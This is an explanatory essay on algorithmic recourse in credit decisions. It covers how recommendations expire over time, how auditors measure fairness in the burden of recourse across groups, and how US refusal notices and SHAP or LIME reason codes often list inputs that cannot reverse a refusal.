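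Suppose a lender requires a monthly surplus of $500, and an applicant with $400 learns that she needs $100 more. After a year she finds better-paid work and earns the extra $100, but her bills have risen by $10 every month, so her surplus is now $380 and the lender refuses her again. She needed an extra $220 to qualify after twelve months. If the lender had told her to add $150 instead of $100, the $50 margin would have covered a delay of five months.

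De Toni and colleagues prove more generally that any fixed safety margin will be too small for some trend and delay. If there is no trend, advice based on people similar to the applicant stays valid, but advice computed for her individually generally can't be optimal, because nobody knows what chance events will affect her. Asking for new advice at the end of the year doesn't solve the problem, because acting on it will also take time.

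They then added artificial trends to three datasets and compared ordinary recourse methods with one that forecasts the trend. On Loan, the ordinary methods worked for 78% to 92% of people at time step 50, and for 7% to 39% at step 100. The forecasting method worked for 82% at step 50 and 72% at step 100, although the second figure varied enormously between runs. It had no advantage on the other two datasets. On Adult, census data that they treat as a lending task, the best ordinary method did as well as the forecasting method at step 100. On COMPAS, which concerns reoffending, the best ordinary method did better, 87% against 78%, because the forecast underestimated the trend. The steps have no stated length and the researchers chose the trends, so nobody can convert these results into months for a real loan.

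On the Loan dataset, only the forecasting method recommended changing income, because income was the input with a trend. Fewer people may therefore be able to follow its advice, even though that advice stays valid longer. An auditor who checks only whether a recommendation will last could still prefer it.

Lenders could address part of this with a promise. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest that recommendations should either hold indefinitely or carry an expiry date, and that anyone who meets the conditions in time should get the favourable decision even if the rules have become stricter. If the rules have become milder, the new ones could apply. This protects an applicant against changes in the model, but a promise to approve a surplus of $500 wouldn't have helped the applicant with rising bills, because she never reached that amount. Competition for limited places can also make advice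 expire, mostly in hiring.

### Finding out what a person can do

The simplest way to learn someone's limits is to ask before recommending anything. Budde and colleagues describe three ways to do this. People can sort the inputs into those they can and can't change, sort them and also rank the changeable ones, or score each for difficulty. Sorting seems to be the most useful. Budde and colleagues report that in a user study by Koh, Kim and Jo (2024), participants benefited more from ruling out changes or setting ranges than from assigning priorities, which they found mentally demanding.

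Answers given beforehand can be wrong. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien worry that people will reject options because of mistaken beliefs about what they can do. Budde and colleagues assume that people answer truthfully, since a false answer only gets them worse advice. That is reasonable as long as people get only advice. But Budde and colleagues also suggest that governments or other third parties could help people who have no feasible change, and they admit that such help would give people a reason to exaggerate their limits.

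A lender can instead show several options and let the applicant choose or adjust them. *GAM Coach* (2023) does this, and according to Budde and colleagues its users preferred personalised plans to generic ones. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien want the options to differ in how long they take and what resources they need, so that at least one is likely to be feasible for a given person. They count only 16 methods out of 60 that try to offer varied options.

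A person's choice shows which of the available options she likes best, but it doesn't establish that she can carry it out. If she can't carry out any of them, she may still pick the least bad one, and the auditor will record it as feasible. The interface therefore needs a "none of these" answer. Listing more options doesn't solve the problem, because too many make it harder to act on any of them.

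Researchers have also tried to measure actionability with a questionnaire. Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, wrote seven statements for people to rate after reading an explanation of a decision. The statements concern whether the information:

- is clear
- explains the reasons for the decision
- fits the person's circumstances
- is socially appropriate
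- helps to correct misunderstandings
- points to at least one feasible action
- breaks actions into steps

They ran two studies, with 165 online participants in total. Both studies tested three kinds of explanation on invented cases about loans and about employees likely to resign. A prototype describes a typical case, a counterfactual describes a changed profile, and a directive recommends specific actions. In the first study, participants saw pairs of explanations and picked the more actionable one, without being told what "actionable" meant. They favoured directives over counterfactuals, and counterfactuals over prototypes. Other participants rated the explanations using the seven statements.

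Singh and colleagues conclude that the ratings agree with the direct comparisons. The agreement is good for directives against prototypes but weak for directives against counterfactuals. In the loan cases, ratings of directives and counterfactuals differed significantly only on the statements about reasons and steps, and in the employee cases only on the one about steps. Ratings on the statement about a feasible action didn't differ significantly in either.

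A bigger problem with using the tool to measure feasibility is that the participants were not the people who would have to change. In the loan cases they imagined being the applicant, so they had no real debts or wages to check the advice against, and in the employee cases they played the supervisor. Singh and colleagues say that they measured perceived actionability. The tool can help a lender write clearer advice, but a high rating from these participants is no reason to think that refused applicants can follow it.

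The best evidence would come from following people who were refused and recording who completed the change, how long it took and whether they were then approved. De Toni and colleagues note that banks hold records of people who reapply, but that these are usually proprietary. Buszydlik (2024), in *Finding Recourse for Algorithmic Recourse*, reviewed 127 publications and found the real-world side of the problem "largely uncharted".

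If a person completes a change, it was feasible for her, but not completing it is weaker evidence that it was infeasible, because she may have borrowed elsewhere or decided that the loan wasn't worth it. Reapplication records would also omit people who never reapply, some of whom stay away because they expect another refusal, so the records alone would probably make recourse look more common than it is. To correct for this, a lender would have to contact people who did not come back and ask them why.

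### Who has the time and money to use recourse

All of these methods also take some of the applicant's time. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano end their paper with an objection they expect: disadvantaged people probably need recourse most often, but have the least time, energy, money and social connections to pursue it. A related worry is that offering recourse shifts blame. If a lender tells an applicant how to get approved and she doesn't do it, the refusal starts to look like her own fault.

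They take the objection seriously but don't accept that it counts against recourse. They argue that people can plan their lives only if they can expect to reverse a bad decision. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a better job, and the job to support a family, so being refused the loan upsets the whole plan. They also point out that recourse already exists and that the well-off have most of it. A rich person can pay a lawyer to get rid of a parking ticket, and a well-connected one can call in a favour to get a job. They want to spread recourse more evenly, and they see no reason why a society couldn't reduce poverty at the same time.

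This is a good answer to the claim that recourse is a distraction, but a lender who sends every refused applicant the same list may still mostly help those who have the means to act on it. Some of their other proposals go further. Relatives or appointed representatives could act for people who can't act for themselves, and panels of affected people and experts, rather than programmers, could decide which changes count as actionable.

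They also propose an upper limit on cost. If even the lowest-cost change exceeds the limit, the applicant still sees it, with a warning that it is probably too burdensome to pursue. An auditor can then count how often this happens, and a high count would suggest a problem that individual effort won't fix. But the count is only as reliable as the limit. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano cite a Federal Reserve report that 46% of US adults in 2015 could not cover a $400 emergency without borrowing or selling something. If the limit were $1,000 for everyone, an audit would class a $900 change as affordable even for these adults.

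## Measuring how the burden falls on different groups

For each refused applicant, an auditor finds either the lowest-cost feasible change or that no change is feasible. To compare groups, the auditor has to summarize these findings as one number per group, and the choice of summary can change the result of the comparison. Popoola and Sheppard, citing the survey by Karimi and colleagues, write that research on fair recourse has mostly compared costs and neglected feasibility.

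### One example measured in six ways

Suppose that 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply to the same lender, which refuses 200 people in A and 400 in B. Of those refused, 10 in A and 160 in B have no feasible change that would get them approved. Everyone else who was refused could get approved with two months of effort. Suppose also that 600 people in each group would repay a loan. The lender wrongly refuses 60 of these people in A and 150 in B, all of whom could get approved with two months of effort.

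In the table, $R$ means the lender refused the person, $F$ means the person has a feasible change, and $Y$ means the person was qualified all along. The change takes $c$ months, and the person belongs to group $g$.

| Measure | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost among the refused | $\mathbb{E}[c \mid R, F, g]$ | 2 months | 2 months |
| Cost per member of the group | $\mathbb{E}[c \mid R, F, g]\cdot P(R, F \mid g)$ | 0.38 months | 0.48 months |
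| Social burden | $\mathbb{E}[c \mid R, F, Y, g]\cdot P(R, F \mid Y, g)$ | 0.20 months | 0.50 months |
| Share of the refused without recourse | $P(\text{not } F \mid R, g)$ | 5% | 40% |
| Share of all applicants without recourse | $P(R, \text{not } F \mid g)$ | 1% | 16% |
| Chance of acceptance within six months of effort | $P(F, c \le 6 \mid R, g)$ | 95% | 60% |

The mean cost covers only refused people who can act to reverse the decision. The cost per member averages their total effort over the whole group, including accepted people, whose effort is zero. Social burden does the same for qualified people only, so it measures effort they should not have had to make. The two shares count people instead of effort. The last measure is the proportion of refused people who could get approved within a set limit.

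By mean cost, the groups are equal. By the share of all applicants without recourse, B is sixteen times worse off.

The first two measures are misleading because someone with no feasible change has no cost to average. The mean leaves that person out, and the cost per member in effect counts their cost as zero. If 50 more people in B lost every feasible change, B's cost per member would fall from 0.48 to 0.38 months and the groups would look equal.

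An auditor could instead count each impossible case as a fixed number of months, but the result then depends on that number. At 24 months, the burden per member is 0.62 months in A and 4.32 in B, about seven times as much. At 60 months, it is 0.98 and 10.08, about ten times as much. Multiplying the mean burden by the refusal rate has the same problem, because the results, 0.40 and 0.80, are the same as if each impossible case counted as two months.

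Nothing about the applicants shows how much effort to assign to people who have no recourse, so it is better to report the share of each group without recourse separately and give effort only for people who have a feasible change. *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse* (Raimondi, Lawrence and Chockler, 2022) proposes a similar method, which first compares the proportion of each group that has recourse and then compares effort only if those proportions are similar. The paper's own tests didn't need the first step, because they set no strict limits on what people could change and everyone had recourse.

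*Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (Kavouras, Tsopelas and colleagues, 2023) looks for actions that work for at least 70% of a group and treats the group's burden as infinite if it finds none. In one subgroup of the Adult census dataset, working overtime and moving into a managerial job would change the prediction for 72% of the men, but the test finds no such action for the women, so the unfairness score is infinite. An infinite score is hard to overlook, but a group where 69% have recourse could get the same score as a group where nobody does.

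*Fair Recourse for All* (2026) also compares how many actions are available to each group, counting an action if it works for at least a set proportion of the group. This comparison is useful only if the actions have different requirements, because five actions that all require savings are no more useful than one to somebody who has no savings.

### Acceptance within a fixed effort

The last measure in the table comes from Guldogan and colleagues (2022), in *Equal Improvability*. A model satisfies equal improvability if this probability is the same for every group $z$:

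$$P\Big(\max_{\mu(\Delta x)\le\delta} f(x+\Delta x)\ge 0.5 \;\Big|\; f(x)<0.5,\ z\Big)$$

Here $f$ is a score, and the lender accepts anyone who scores at least 0.5. The function $\mu$ measures effort, and $\delta$ is the most effort anyone may make. Only changes that make a person better qualified count, such as a higher salary. Changing an input with no direct bearing on repayment does not count, even if it would raise the score.

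Extreme cases affect the proportion of people accepted much less than they affect the mean effort. Among $n$ refused people, one person who needs a very large effort $M$ adds about $M/n$ to the mean but can change the proportion by at most $1/n$. People with no feasible change count as not accepted, so the auditor doesn't need to invent an effort value for them.

Bounded effort, an earlier measure by Heidari and colleagues, divides by the number of people in the whole group instead of the number refused. In the example, it gives 19% for A and 24% for B, so B appears to do better because the lender refused more of its members. Guldogan and colleagues prove that any model that equalises two of the acceptance rate, improvability and bounded effort must also equalise the third. A model whose acceptance rates differ between groups therefore cannot equalise both improvability and bounded effort.

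The effort limit can still hide a gap between groups. With a limit of one month, nobody in either group gets approved, so the groups look equal at 0%. An auditor should report results at several limits. If the limit is a period of time and the auditor counts only feasible changes, the result is 100% minus the percentage of refused people who have no recourse in that period.

Guldogan and colleagues also trained models to reduce the disparity, which they define as the largest difference between a group's rate and the overall rate. On German credit data, with groups over and under thirty, their best method reduced the disparity from 4.1 to 1.5 percentage points, while the error rate rose from 22.0% to 23.7%. They let everyone move up one level in checking account, savings, housing and occupation, so that an unskilled worker could become a skilled one. Because the allowance is the same for everyone,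 their method measures actionable change. Budde and colleagues warn that fairness studies that ignore personal limits can miss groups for whom recourse doesn't work.

### Equal acceptance rates with unequal recourse

A lender can treat groups equally in its decisions and still leave one of them much further from approval. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) shows this with two groups whose incomes both average zero after centring. Incomes are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 2 in the other. The lender approves everyone with an income above zero, and in the example this rule is always right.

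Half of each group gets approved and the model makes no errors, so the usual tests of fair prediction find nothing wrong. But the refused people in the second group are further below the cut. For a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, their average distance from it is

$$\mathbb{E}[-X \mid X<0]=\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.8\,\sigma$$

This gives about 0.8 for the first group and 1.6 for the second. With one unit of effort, 68% of the refused people in the first group could get approved, compared with 38% in the second. Social burden is zero in both groups because the lender refused nobody who was qualified, so an auditor who used social burden alone would miss this difference.

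The gap between the groups depends on the scale used to measure effort. Suppose the groups are equally large and the auditor measures effort in percentiles of the combined population, as Ustun and colleagues do. The average refused person then has to move up about 20 percentiles in the first group and 30 in the second. If the auditor uses percentiles within each group, both groups average 25. The choice of scale should depend on what makes income hard to raise. If incomes in the second group vary widely because its members often change jobs, raising income by 1.6 units may be no harder for them than raising it by 0.8 is for the first group.

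Averages can also hide gaps between similar people. Ustun and colleagues trained a model on German credit data without gender, and found that the cost of recourse could still differ between men and women who had the same actual outcome and similar predicted risk. Raimondi and colleagues used sex as the protected attribute in the same dataset and found that the protected group's average cost was about 1.3 times the other group's. When they compared each member of the protected group only with the most similar fifth of applicants, the ratio was about 3.

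Von Kügelgen and colleagues ask whether a person's cost of recourse would have been the same if they had belonged to another group. Answering this requires a causal model that predicts how the person's other inputs would have differed. In a small study on the Adult dataset, they took ten people with unfavourable predictions from each of eight groups defined by sex, age and nationality. The largest difference was for an older woman from outside the US who worked 25 hours a week. Her lowest-cost action was to work 92 hours a week, at a cost of 67. Had she been an older American man, it would have been to get a professional degree and take a private-sector job, at a cost of 5.5.

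These numbers are not good evidence of how much harder recourse is for her. The 67 is 92 minus 25, so each extra hour a week counts as one unit, while several levels of education together count as about five. The gap could be much smaller if the scale gave a professional degree a high cost. The recommendations are more informative than the costs, since hardly anyone can work 92 hours a week.

### Changing the model or changing people's circumstances

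Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse Across Groups*, were the first to try to train models that equalise the difficulty of recourse across groups. They measure difficulty as the distance from a refused person to the model's decision boundary and penalise the model for any difference between two groups' average distances. Each new boundary changes who gets refused, so they recalculate the averages and retrain the model several times.

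They tested this on three credit datasets and one on reoffending, using support vector machines, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. With curved boundaries, the method reduced the gap by 51% to 100% on the training data but by only 23% to 55% on new data. With straight boundaries, it reduced the gap on new data by 0% to 29%. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. A second method, which reweights the training examples and works with any model that accepts weights, reduced the gap on new data by 14% to 100%, but in some cases lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points.

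Gupta and colleagues say that recourse must be feasible to be useful. They give the example of a lender that tells one group to double its net worth and another to take an inexpensive course in money management. But they deliberately leave out the action set, and their experiments treat every input as equally hard to change. The distance to the decision boundary can therefore depend on inputs that nobody can change, and one group may have no feasible change even when the model shows no gap in distance between groups.

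One case for equalising recourse across groups rests on agency, meaning that people should be able to act to improve their situation. Its proponents object to a system that gives one group only token recourse, though they don't claim that every decision must offer recourse. They also reject the complaint that equalising recourse lowers the bar for disadvantaged people, because that complaint assumes the bar was set correctly. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that the bar was wrong in any particular case. A lender would need repayment data to check whether its own bar was wrong.

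They also consider leaving the model unchanged and equalising only the difficulty of the recommended changes. A lender could do this by recommending harder changes to the group for which recourse is easier. They reject the idea because people in that group could ignore the advice and make an easier change.

The requirements set by a model trained to equalise recourse may also change over time. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (Bell, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) tests Gupta and colleagues' method in a simulation where applicants respond to the model and the model then changes. In one run, applicants at first had to raise one input to get approved, but fifteen steps later they had to lower both inputs, so anyone who had followed the original advice would have moved in the wrong direction. The simulations also show that time alone is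 a poor measure of burden, because people in the disadvantaged group made more total effort but took nearly the same time to get a positive outcome.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that changing the model doesn't help much for the two income distributions. A rule based on income alone would have to approve everyone or no one to make recourse equal. A lower cutoff for the second group could equalise the average distances, but only by approving about 96% of that group.

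Another proposal is to change people's circumstances rather than the model. In one version, everyone in the second group whose income is below −1.5 gets a subsidy of 1.5. This reduces that group's average distance from 1.6 to about 0.9, compared with 0.8 in the first group, without changing any of the lender's decisions. Society pays for the subsidy, whereas the lender bears the cost of changing the model. One drawback is that someone at −1.6 moves up to −0.1, overtaking someone at −1.4 who gets nothing.

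### Counting refusals and wrongful refusals

Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, argue that equal mean cost is the wrong target because it ignores how many people need recourse. They applied Gupta and colleagues' method to a synthetic dataset and found similar mean costs in both groups. But the model rejected many more people in one group, so that group's cost per member was much higher.

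They then distinguish refused people who were qualified from those who were not, using Milli and colleagues' idea of social burden. A qualified person who is refused has to change only because the model made a mistake. The burden on a group depends on how often the model wrongly refuses its qualified members and how far those people are from approval. Groups with the same rate of wrongful refusals can still differ in that distance, and therefore in burden.

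They also object to judging fairness only by the gap between groups. A lender can close the gap by increasing the burden on the better-off group, so they recommend also reporting the burden on the worst-off group.

Their training method, MISOB, starts with an ordinary model. It calculates a burden $b_i$ for each person in the training data, which is the cost of recourse if the person is qualified but refused, and zero otherwise. It then trains the model again, giving each of the $N$ people the weight

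$$w_i = 1+\alpha N\,\frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}$$

and repeats both steps. In their main tests $\alpha$ is 0.3, so in a dataset of 1,000 people, someone who bears 1% of the total burden gets a weight of 4 and someone with no burden gets a weight of 1. The model therefore tries harder to accept qualified people whom it had left far from approval. Training doesn't require knowing anyone's group, although checking the result does.

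The table shows results for a neural network on the Adult dataset, using one of the three recourse methods tested and grouping people by race. The alternative is a standard correction that flips some decisions at random until qualified people in each group are equally likely to be accepted. Burden is a distance between profiles, so it has no natural unit.

| | Ordinary model | Standard correction | MISOB |
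|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81% | 80% | 82% |
| Social burden, worst-off group | 4.56 | 4.96 | 3.01 |
| Largest gap in social burden | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Qualified people accepted, lowest group | 27% | 37% | 52% |

With MISOB, the gap grew from 0.03 to 0.85, but every group's average burden fell. An auditor who looked only at the gap would have preferred the ordinary model. The worst-off group's burden also fell with the other two recourse methods, and when Barrainkua and colleagues grouped people by gender or by both race and gender.

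The comparison with the standard correction is less convincing. With people grouped by gender, the corrected model accepted almost nobody of either sex, which makes the groups equal but the model useless. The reported accuracy of 80% is also hard to explain, because about 76% of people in the Adult dataset have the unfavourable outcome, so a model that refused everyone would have about that accuracy.

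Results on two credit datasets show the same pattern but are much noisier. On German Credit, the neural network's worst-group burden fell from 30.9 to 13.8, with standard deviations of 61 and 39 over ten runs. On Give Me Some Credit, the ordinary neural network was right only 56% of the time on data split evenly between the two outcomes, hardly better than guessing.

Social burden is also hard to measure outside a benchmark. Adult records the true outcome for everyone, but a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It would have to estimate this, for example by approving a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse. Social burden also counts only qualified people, so it excludes someone who would have defaulted and has no way to become a better risk.

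### Whether fairer predictions bring fairer recourse

Auditors could rely on the older and better-tested measures of predictive fairness if making predictions fairer also made recourse fairer. Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, tested this on five datasets, with three types of model and three programs that generate counterfactual explanations. They sampled up to 50 refused people per group and produced 3,357 counterfactuals. Their main measure, the proximity gap, is how much further refused people in the disadvantaged group are from their counterfactuals, on average, than refused people in the other group. They measure the gap on a scale from 0 to 1 and count it as zero if it favours the disadvantaged group.

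They tried three ways of adjusting the training data:

- Reweighting gives more weight to combinations of group and outcome that are rare in the data.
- Uniform resampling copies people from underrepresented groups until the groups are balanced.
- Preferential resampling copies or removes people near the decision boundary.

Reweighting and uniform resampling often made predictions fairer, but they increased the average proximity gap from 0.0076 to 0.0121 and 0.0125, respectively. Preferential resampling did better. It brought the groups' acceptance rates much closer together on the hardest datasets and more than halved the gap in how far counterfactuals end up past the decision threshold, from 0.200 to 0.0925.

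The differences between the adjustments were statistically significant for proximity ($p = 0.0016$) but not for the distance past the threshold ($p = 0.58$), so the second improvement may be due to chance. The proximity gaps are also tiny on a scale from 0 to 1. Because gaps that favour the disadvantaged group count as zero, random variation can only push the average up. This matters most for German Credit, where only 14 people in the disadvantaged group were refused.

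Preferential resampling also introduced a disparity in favour of women on the Adult dataset with logistic regression. Qualified women went from being 0.93 times as likely as qualified men to get a favourable prediction to 1.77 times as likely, far outside the range of 0.80 to 1.25 that Cavus and Yardimci treat as fair.

The What-If program, which looks for the most similar person the model already accepts, produced clearly larger proximity gaps than MOC, which can construct new profiles. What-If finds few good matches for a group with few accepted people in the data, so some of the gap comes from the search rather than the lender's model. An auditor who finds a gap with one program should check it with another before blaming the lender.

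The study can't show which groups have more people without recourse, because the programs found a valid counterfactual for every person. The only inputs it describes as frozen are protected ones such as sex, so a counterfactual could presumably erase a missed payment. Kothari and colleagues applied fuller rules about how inputs can change to HELOC, one of the study's five datasets. They found that fixed predictions, which people cannot change through any allowed action, were common and that their number could vary significantly between models. They suggest calculating the share of fixed predictions while choosing a model's settings, since settings that are equally accurate on the training data can differ substantially in how many people they leave without recourse. A lender that knows applicants' groups could also calculate this share for each group.

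## Credit: reasons that applicants are given and changes that they can make

Credit should be the easiest of the four domains in which to offer recourse. A refused borrower can usually apply again, to the same lender or to another with a different model. Many of the inputs, such as card balances, depend on what the borrower does and can change within months. US lenders must also tell applicants why they were refused.

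However, applications to other lenders can leave inquiries on the borrower's credit report, and a large number of inquiries can lower their score.

### What a refusal notice contains

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the US law against discrimination in lending, requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal in an adverse action notice. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives a lender 30 days from a complete application to notify the applicant. It sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must be the ones the lender actually used, but the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a notice can list "length of residence" without saying that it was too short. An applicant may therefore learn which input mattered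 but not which way to change it, or by how much.

A lender can also combine the notice with a counteroffer, such as a smaller loan. An applicant who can use the smaller loan has recourse without waiting, but the lender need not keep the offer open for any particular time.

Under the commentary, lenders may choose the reasons in several ways. They can, for example, compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants and list the factors where she falls furthest below it. Lenders with more complex models often use SHAP or LIME, two programs that score how much each input contributed to a prediction. SHAP divides the difference between the prediction and a baseline among the inputs. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's predictions for inputs close to the applicant's and uses the simple model's weights as the scores.

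The inputs that contributed most to a refusal may not be the ones that could reverse it. Suppose that the average applicant scores 2.5 points and a lender approves anyone who scores at least 0. Compared with the average, one applicant loses 3 points for past late payments, 1 for using most of her credit limit and 0.5 for a low income, which leaves her at −2. She can't erase the late payments, and paying off her cards would add 1.5 points, which isn't enough. A much higher income would add 2.5 points and get her approved, yet income comes last when the reasons are ranked by points lost. The commentary accepts the comparison with the average applicant, which would produce this ranking.

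### How often the listed reasons change nothing

Cheon and colleagues tested how often this happens. They trained three types of model on each of three public lending datasets and generated four reasons for each person a model refused. They then checked whether changing any one of the inputs named in those reasons, within rules meant to hold for everyone, could lead to approval.

In one example, an XGBoost model trained on givemecredit rejected an applicant. The four reasons SHAP gave were a history of late payment, credit utilisation (the share of available credit in use), age and number of dependants. The rules treat all but utilisation as unchangeable, and no allowed change in utilisation would have led to approval. Changes to two inputs that SHAP left out, monthly income and having multiple credit lines, would have led to approval.

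Even with the better list, a reader can't tell whether this applicant should open credit lines or close them. Any allowed change to the credit-lines input would succeed, but the published rules contradict each other on the direction of the change, as they do for real-estate loans. Opening several lines may be difficult for someone a lender has just refused, and closing them may require paying off debts.

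The table shows the results for logistic regression, as shares of the people refused.

| | heloc | german | givemecredit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No allowed change works | 22.2% | 7.4% | 15.6% |
| Only changing two or more inputs works | 36.8% | 18.3% | 12.0% |
| Changing one input works | 41.0% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| SHAP lists at least one input that works alone | 22.7% | 0.0% | 53.2% |
| LIME lists at least one input that works alone | 7.3% | 8.3% | 34.5% |
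| SHAP does so after skipping unchangeable inputs | 29.7% | 34.9% | 66.9% |

On heloc, 77.3% of the SHAP lists contained no input that could reverse the decision if changed alone. This is only partly due to SHAP, because 59% of the people refused had no such input. Among the 41% who did, SHAP listed one for a little over half and LIME for fewer than one in five. The clearest evidence against SHAP comes from the german dataset, where three-quarters of the people refused could have reversed the decision by changing one input, but SHAP didn't list such an input for any of them.

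Leaving out unchangeable inputs helps but doesn't solve the problem. Even if people can generally change an input, doing so may not help a particular applicant, as with credit utilisation in the example. However, the test is slightly too strict for applicants who need to change two inputs together, because it counts their list as a failure even if the four reasons include both.

The results also depend on how the data record each input. The main experiment divided income and utilisation into bands, and 43.3% of the SHAP lists for the XGBoost model on givemecredit contained no input that the applicant could change by itself to get approved. When Cheon and colleagues repeated the test with exact amounts and somewhat different rules, the figure was 72%.

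The second test also shows that a notice can mislead applicants if it leaves out the direction and size of a change. For one applicant with a monthly income of 4,100, the only change in income that would lead to approval was a drop of at least 581. Another applicant was using 99% of her available credit. The model would approve her if she reduced this to below 50.4% or to between 65.1% and 67.7%, but not in between. With a $5,000 credit limit, she would be approved if she paid off $1,600 or $2,500, but denied if she paid off $2,000. A notice that listed "credit utilisation" would be accurate but could still lead her to pay off the wrong amount.

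Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME lists in this test contained an input that worked when changed alone, kept working past some threshold, and had to change in the direction most people would expect.

Cheon and colleagues suggest choosing reasons by responsiveness score, the share of allowed changes to an input that lead to approval. Changing any one input on such a list can be enough for approval, but applicants who can't get approved by changing a single input receive no list. On the heloc dataset with logistic regression, this was 59% of those refused. The approach may also conflict with the commentary, which says that a lender can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. If late payments were the main reason, a notice that mentioned only income would break that rule. It would be safer to send two lists, one of reasons for the refusal and one of changes that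 would reverse it.

These experiments used public data and models that the researchers trained themselves. They show that a common way of choosing reasons can fail badly, but they don't measure how often real lenders' notices are useless. They also did not account for how long a change would take. In the heloc data, one allowed change moves an applicant's last missed payment from within the past five years to more than five years ago, and adds five years to her account history as a side effect. The audit therefore counts someone as having recourse even if all she can do is wait five years.

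### Money, time and unstable income

The applicant using 99% of a $5,000 limit owes $4,950. To get below 50.4%, she has to pay off about $2,430. If she has enough savings, she can do it today. Otherwise, the time it takes depends on how much she can pay each month and on the interest rate. Suppose the card charges 2% a month and she stops using it. At $200 a month, it would take about 20 months. At $100 a month, it would take more than 16 years, because $99 of her first payment would go to interest.

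Savings are very unequally distributed. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, the median white family had about $285,000 in wealth, compared with about $62,000 for the median Hispanic family and $45,000 for the median Black family. Much of this wealth is in houses and pensions, which people can't easily use to pay off a card. The figures don't show how many refused applicants in each group could find $2,430, but they are a good reason not to assume the proportions are equal.

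An unstable income creates a different difficulty. Someone whose monthly income alternates between $2,400 and $3,800 averages $3,100. If the lender requires $3,000 and looks at the latest month, whether she qualifies depends on when she applies. If it looks at a yearly average, she qualifies, but she may have to use her card again in a bad month, undoing her progress on her debt. A change is feasible for her only if she can keep it up until the lender checks.

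### People whom the data barely describe

Some people have too little credit history for a lender to score. In 2015 the CFPB estimated that 11.0% of US adults, about 26 million people, were "credit invisible" in 2010, meaning that they had no credit record. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara, 2025) lowered that figure to 5.8%, because the original data had left out people whose records contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts.

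The correction matters less for recourse than it seems to, because most of the people it removed from the first category moved into another, those with a record but no score. The correction lowered the total share of adults without a score in 2010 only from 19.3% to 18.4%. Having a credit record hardly helps someone get a loan if it contains only an unpaid bill in collection.

By 2020, fewer adults lacked a credit score. Kambara found that 2.7% of adults had no credit record and 9.8% had a record without a score, about 32 million people in total. More of the unscored records lacked recent activity than had too little information. These numbers come from one commercial scoring model, and another might score some of the same people.

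Kambara leaves a breakdown by race to later work. The 2015 report found that about 15% of Black and Hispanic adults had no credit record, compared with 9% of white adults. The CFPB has since corrected the data behind those figures, so they can't serve as current estimates, and the correction doesn't show whether the gap has grown or shrunk.

People who do have scores can also have inaccurate ones. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) combined credit records for 50 million Americans with data on mortgages and household characteristics. A widely used credit score was 7% to 9% worse at predicting default for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for others. The comparison used AUC, the probability that the score ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter.

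Better models wouldn't fix much of this. Blattner and Nelson tried training a separate model for each group and giving some groups more weight in training, but neither reduced the gap meaningfully. Differences in credit records, such as fewer loans, shorter histories and past defaults, explained about half of the gap. In a simulation of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for everyone reduced the gap in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants went to people whom it would have been efficient to approve all along.

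Blattner and Nelson also found a way to estimate how many refused applicants were qualified, which an auditor must know to measure social burden. They looked at whether refused mortgage applicants repaid their other debts, such as car loans. Among approved applicants, this measure was highly correlated with mortgage default.

They don't study recourse, but their model has a consequence for it. Suppose that a lender knows how noisy a score is and corrects for this. When the score rises by one point, the lender's estimate of the applicant improves by

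$$k=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\nu^2}$$

points, where $\sigma$ is the spread of true risk among applicants and $\nu$ is the spread of the noise. Blattner and Nelson estimate that $\nu$ is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. If it equals $\sigma$ for everyone else and $\sigma$ is the same in both groups, $k$ is 0.5 for them and about 0.17 for minority applicants. A 30-point improvement then counts as 15 points for one applicant and about 5 for the other. Real lenders use other information too, so the difference is probably smaller, but the example shows how the same effort can earn less for someone with a thin file.

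The obvious change for someone with a thin credit file is to build a longer record, but that usually requires somebody to lend to them first. Blattner and Nelson describe how unequal access to credit produces unequal credit records later.

Benchmark datasets tend to leave out people with thin credit files. The original heloc data contain 10,459 applications, but Cheon and colleagues used 5,842 after removing rows and inputs with missing data. People with thin files are probably more likely to have missing data, in which case the audit removed many of the applicants for whom recourse is hardest. The givemecredit dataset includes only people who already have a loan.

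### Correcting the report

An applicant whose record is wrong may not need any money. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender to say whether it relied on a credit report. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four factors that lowered it, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them. These disclosures don't replace the lender's own reasons, so an applicant may receive two different lists.

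Even a reason that an applicant can't change can help her find an error in her credit record. A history of late payment offers her no recourse if she did pay late, but if the late payments were someone else's, she knows from the notice what to dispute.

The best evidence on how often correcting a credit report matters is still a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study, in which 1,001 consumers had help checking their reports and disputing errors. About one in five got something corrected, 13% saw a score change, and about 5% moved into a better risk category. Most corrections therefore don't change a lending decision, although 5% of US adults would be more than 12 million people. The study covered consumers in general, so the share could be higher among people a lender has just refused.

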